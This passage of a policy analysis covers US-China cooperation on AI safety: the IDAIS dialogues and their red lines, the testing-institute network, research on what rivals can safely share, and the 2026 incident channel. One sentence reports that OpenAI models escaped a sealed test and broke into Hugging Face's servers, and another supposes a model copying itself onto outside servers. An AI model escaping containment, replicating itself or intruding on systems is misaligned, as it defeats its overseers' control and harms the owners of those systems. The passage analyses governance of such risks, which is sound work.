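Ties mattered here, since guards and managers at a secret Russian site had little reason to admit American strangers. But both sides already had an interest in cooperating. Congress had voted money to secure Soviet weapons in late 1991, before the directors' visits, and the Russian laboratories badly needed funds. Governments had also ordered the 1988 experiment. Russia ended most of the joint work in 2014, when relations broke down over Ukraine, although the scientists had known each other for more than 20 years. Their ties made an agreed policy workable but could not sustain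 it once one government lost interest.

The 1988 experiment also settled how countries that disagree about the size of an explosion can measure it, which is by putting instruments beside it. AI researchers have yet to settle how to measure how dangerous a model is, and two laboratories may get different results from the same test if they set it up differently.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

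The nearest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II talks, in which scientists or former officials meet without formally representing their governments. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, runs the series.

| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
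|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety testing and monitoring by developers, red lines that others can verify, systems with safety built in |
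| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific about what AI systems must never do. Under its red lines, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or deceive designers or regulators about any of this. The statement also asked governments to register the largest training runs and to open their markets only to countries whose rules met a common standard. It called for visiting researcher programmes too, so the signatories saw researcher mobility as part of the remedy.

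The group is small and stable. According to IDAIS's published lists, seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. Several of the regular signatories also helped steer the Singapore Consensus.

Some of the Chinese signatories are close to the state, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and, in 2025, two staff members of CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. No serving American official signed any of the first four statements. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials the next day or soon after, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically. None of the five meetings took place in the United States. If the dialogues work as Haas describes, they should have more effect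 on China than on the United States.

### Traces in official policy

The clearest trace of these ties is in what China's leaders say. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in a speech quoted by MIRI, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. The conference chair's statement (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Both resemble the Venice statement, which asked for early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness.

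The resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it appears. Xue Lan's committee included human control of AI in its 2021 ethical norms, two years before the first dialogue. Chinese law has also long had provisions on warning and emergency response for disasters such as floods and epidemics, and officials could have applied them to AI without drawing on anything from Venice. Xue was on both sides of the exchange, which makes it even harder to tell who influenced whom.

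Company commitments offer a sharper test of influence, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments in Seoul. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the same statement, but ByteDance did not sign in Seoul. The difference may be that Zhang ran his company. Zhipu may also have already wanted an international reputation, which would explain both signatures.

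There is less evidence of influence outside China. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in an article on AI red lines, which shows that people who debate policy read it. Companies ignored the statement's most expensive request, that they spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Olson's count put safety staff at about 3 percent of the workforce of four leading companies, a share so far below a third that the difference between staff numbers and budgets doesn't matter.

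### Official science and the network of institutes

Unlike the dialogues, the *International AI Safety Report* has a formal link to governments. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of the panel that advises Bengio, the report's chair. Stephen Clare, the report's lead writer, told China Daily that the original aim was to give governments shared evidence, because they did not agree on the technical facts. Haas describes the same need for interpretation.

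But the panel gives only technical feedback, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses no policy. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, also refused to make recommendations because the co-chairs thought they would politicise its evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Avoiding recommendations makes it easier for rival governments to keep taking part, but it removes the common policy aim, one of Haas's four conditions. The dialogues' signatories have such an aim but no official role. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging behind.

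Government testing institutes come closest to Haas's last step, in which experts gain positions inside the state. Their international network can run joint tests with its own software. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network was founded. China's has not yet joined the network. Instead, CAICT launched a separate initiative in Geneva in July 2026 that invites organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources.

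The network's membership follows older alliances more than ties between researchers. Since 2017, American safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other country, yet China was not among the first members. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, attributes the institute's close partnership with the American government to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. The White House still held up Britain's access to new models in September.

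Bradley can imagine institutes warning China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment study of China's institute likewise describes that institute as a possible way to deal with shared dangers. Neither source describes a working arrangement, and someone would have to decide in advance what such a warning could contain.

### What rivals can share

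Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, worked out which kinds of safety research two rivals could do together without harming themselves. They asked whether cooperation would advance the most powerful AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. Of the four subjects they considered, they judged verification research and shared protocols safer than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

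A protocol for reporting AI incidents sets out what two governments count as an incident, how serious it must be before they report it, and what they tell each other. It doesn't make anyone's models more capable, because it only records what both sides already know. Neither government has to reveal how its systems work or give the other access to them. The remaining risk is mostly political, since countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. A very detailed protocol could also touch on national security, but the two sides can leave those topics out.

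A joint test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks does not itself improve any model, although developers may work harder to beat a difficult benchmark. The bigger problem is that testers have to draw out the most a model can do, and a rival who learns their techniques can use them on its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test also shows a country how close its own model is to a dangerous ability. A realistic test may reveal weaknesses in actual computer networks, and the partners may need privileged access to each other's models. Joint tests of whether models give false or biased answers carry much less of these risks.

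Verification falls between these examples. Checking how much computing power a training run used is fairly safe if both sides know in advance what the check can reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory using only approved sensors of fixed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool that would let it cheat. Developing the tool in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make such a flaw harder to hide.

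Bucknall and colleagues judged the four subjects by reasoning and did not measure any leaks. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio is a co-author, so some of the group had a reason to look for subjects where cooperation seems possible. Their ranking is still persuasive because it matches how governments have behaved. They report that in the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons.

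The scientists at the London dialogue made a similar distinction. In their statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they ask leading countries to build domestic capacity to test models for cyberattack and biological abilities. They ask for cooperation across borders only on signs of misuse and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They expect criminals and other small groups to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, which gives the United States and China a common threat.

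Long stays abroad would add most to cooperation on subjects that require tacit knowledge, such as how to test a dangerous model well, but these are the subjects that rivals are least willing to share. The stays would add least where rivals could agree soon, such as on the definition of an incident, which officials can negotiate by email and in a few meetings.

### The 2026 talks

The United States and China began official talks on AI under President Biden. Biden and Xi discussed AI at their 2023 summit, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

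On September 25, 2026, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI, according to the two texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said that the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments have therefore made little progress toward a shared vocabulary, although the channel is the kind of low-risk protocol that Bucknall and colleagues recommend.

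Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work, and Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in written statements from the talks. The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

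China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the organization as a counterweight to American influence, and argues that China, like the United States, cares more about who has access to AI than about what the systems do. The United States signed a rival statement on AI opportunity with 34 other countries in June.

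Governments' submissions to the United Nations fit the view that interests come first. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its July meeting on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Haas's comparison between countries also fits this view. The United States has the largest community of AI safety researchers, and its president opposes the global rules that many of them want.

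The incident channel came ten days after China's new exit rules took effect, in a year when Chinese researchers found it harder to enter the United States. This timing counts against the claim that governments cooperate only when researchers can move freely. Fear of AI is a simpler explanation for the channel. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and by September prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter rules.

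The record is weaker evidence against a more modest claim about mobility. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which takes little trust, while verifying each other's claims would take much more. The Chinese scientists who speak to both sides built their ties decades ago, so restrictions in 2026 will affect their successors more than them.

### Who takes part, and who can travel

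The two governments announced the dialogue's purpose and date but not its participants. In Geneva in 2024, diplomats and national-security officials led both delegations. The next American team may be similar. A June 2026 order on access to new models gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and only a consulting role to the standards agency NIST, whose AI centre tests models and belongs to the international network. If the same agencies run the dialogue, the officials who know the foreign testers best will have a secondary role.

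Ties between researchers matter most for a channel through which governments report AI incidents to each other. If a Chinese official reported that a model had copied itself onto outside servers, someone in Washington would have to judge within hours whether the report was plausible and what to ask next. A person who has tested models for this behavior, and who knows the laboratory or someone who works there, would do this better than a diplomat. Few Americans have worked in a Chinese laboratory, so Washington would probably depend on researchers of Chinese origin, whom recent investigations have made most wary of contact.

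Yao and Zhang's attendance at the London meeting in April 2026 is one good sign that exit rules have not cut off the scientists' dialogues. Photographs in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) show both men there. By then, according to Bloomberg, Beijing had been limiting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies for months. But both men are senior professors whom the state has reason to trust, much like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, and the meeting took place five months before the new rules took effect.

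Company researchers are the most important to track because they know the most powerful models. At the two dialogues in China, people from Chinese companies signed six times. At the first two in Europe, only one did, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. All four meetings took place before the reported travel limits, and a signature doesn't prove that someone attended. If no Chinese company researcher signs at the next dialogue outside China, the travel limits will be one possible reason, but few company researchers took part in meetings abroad even before them.
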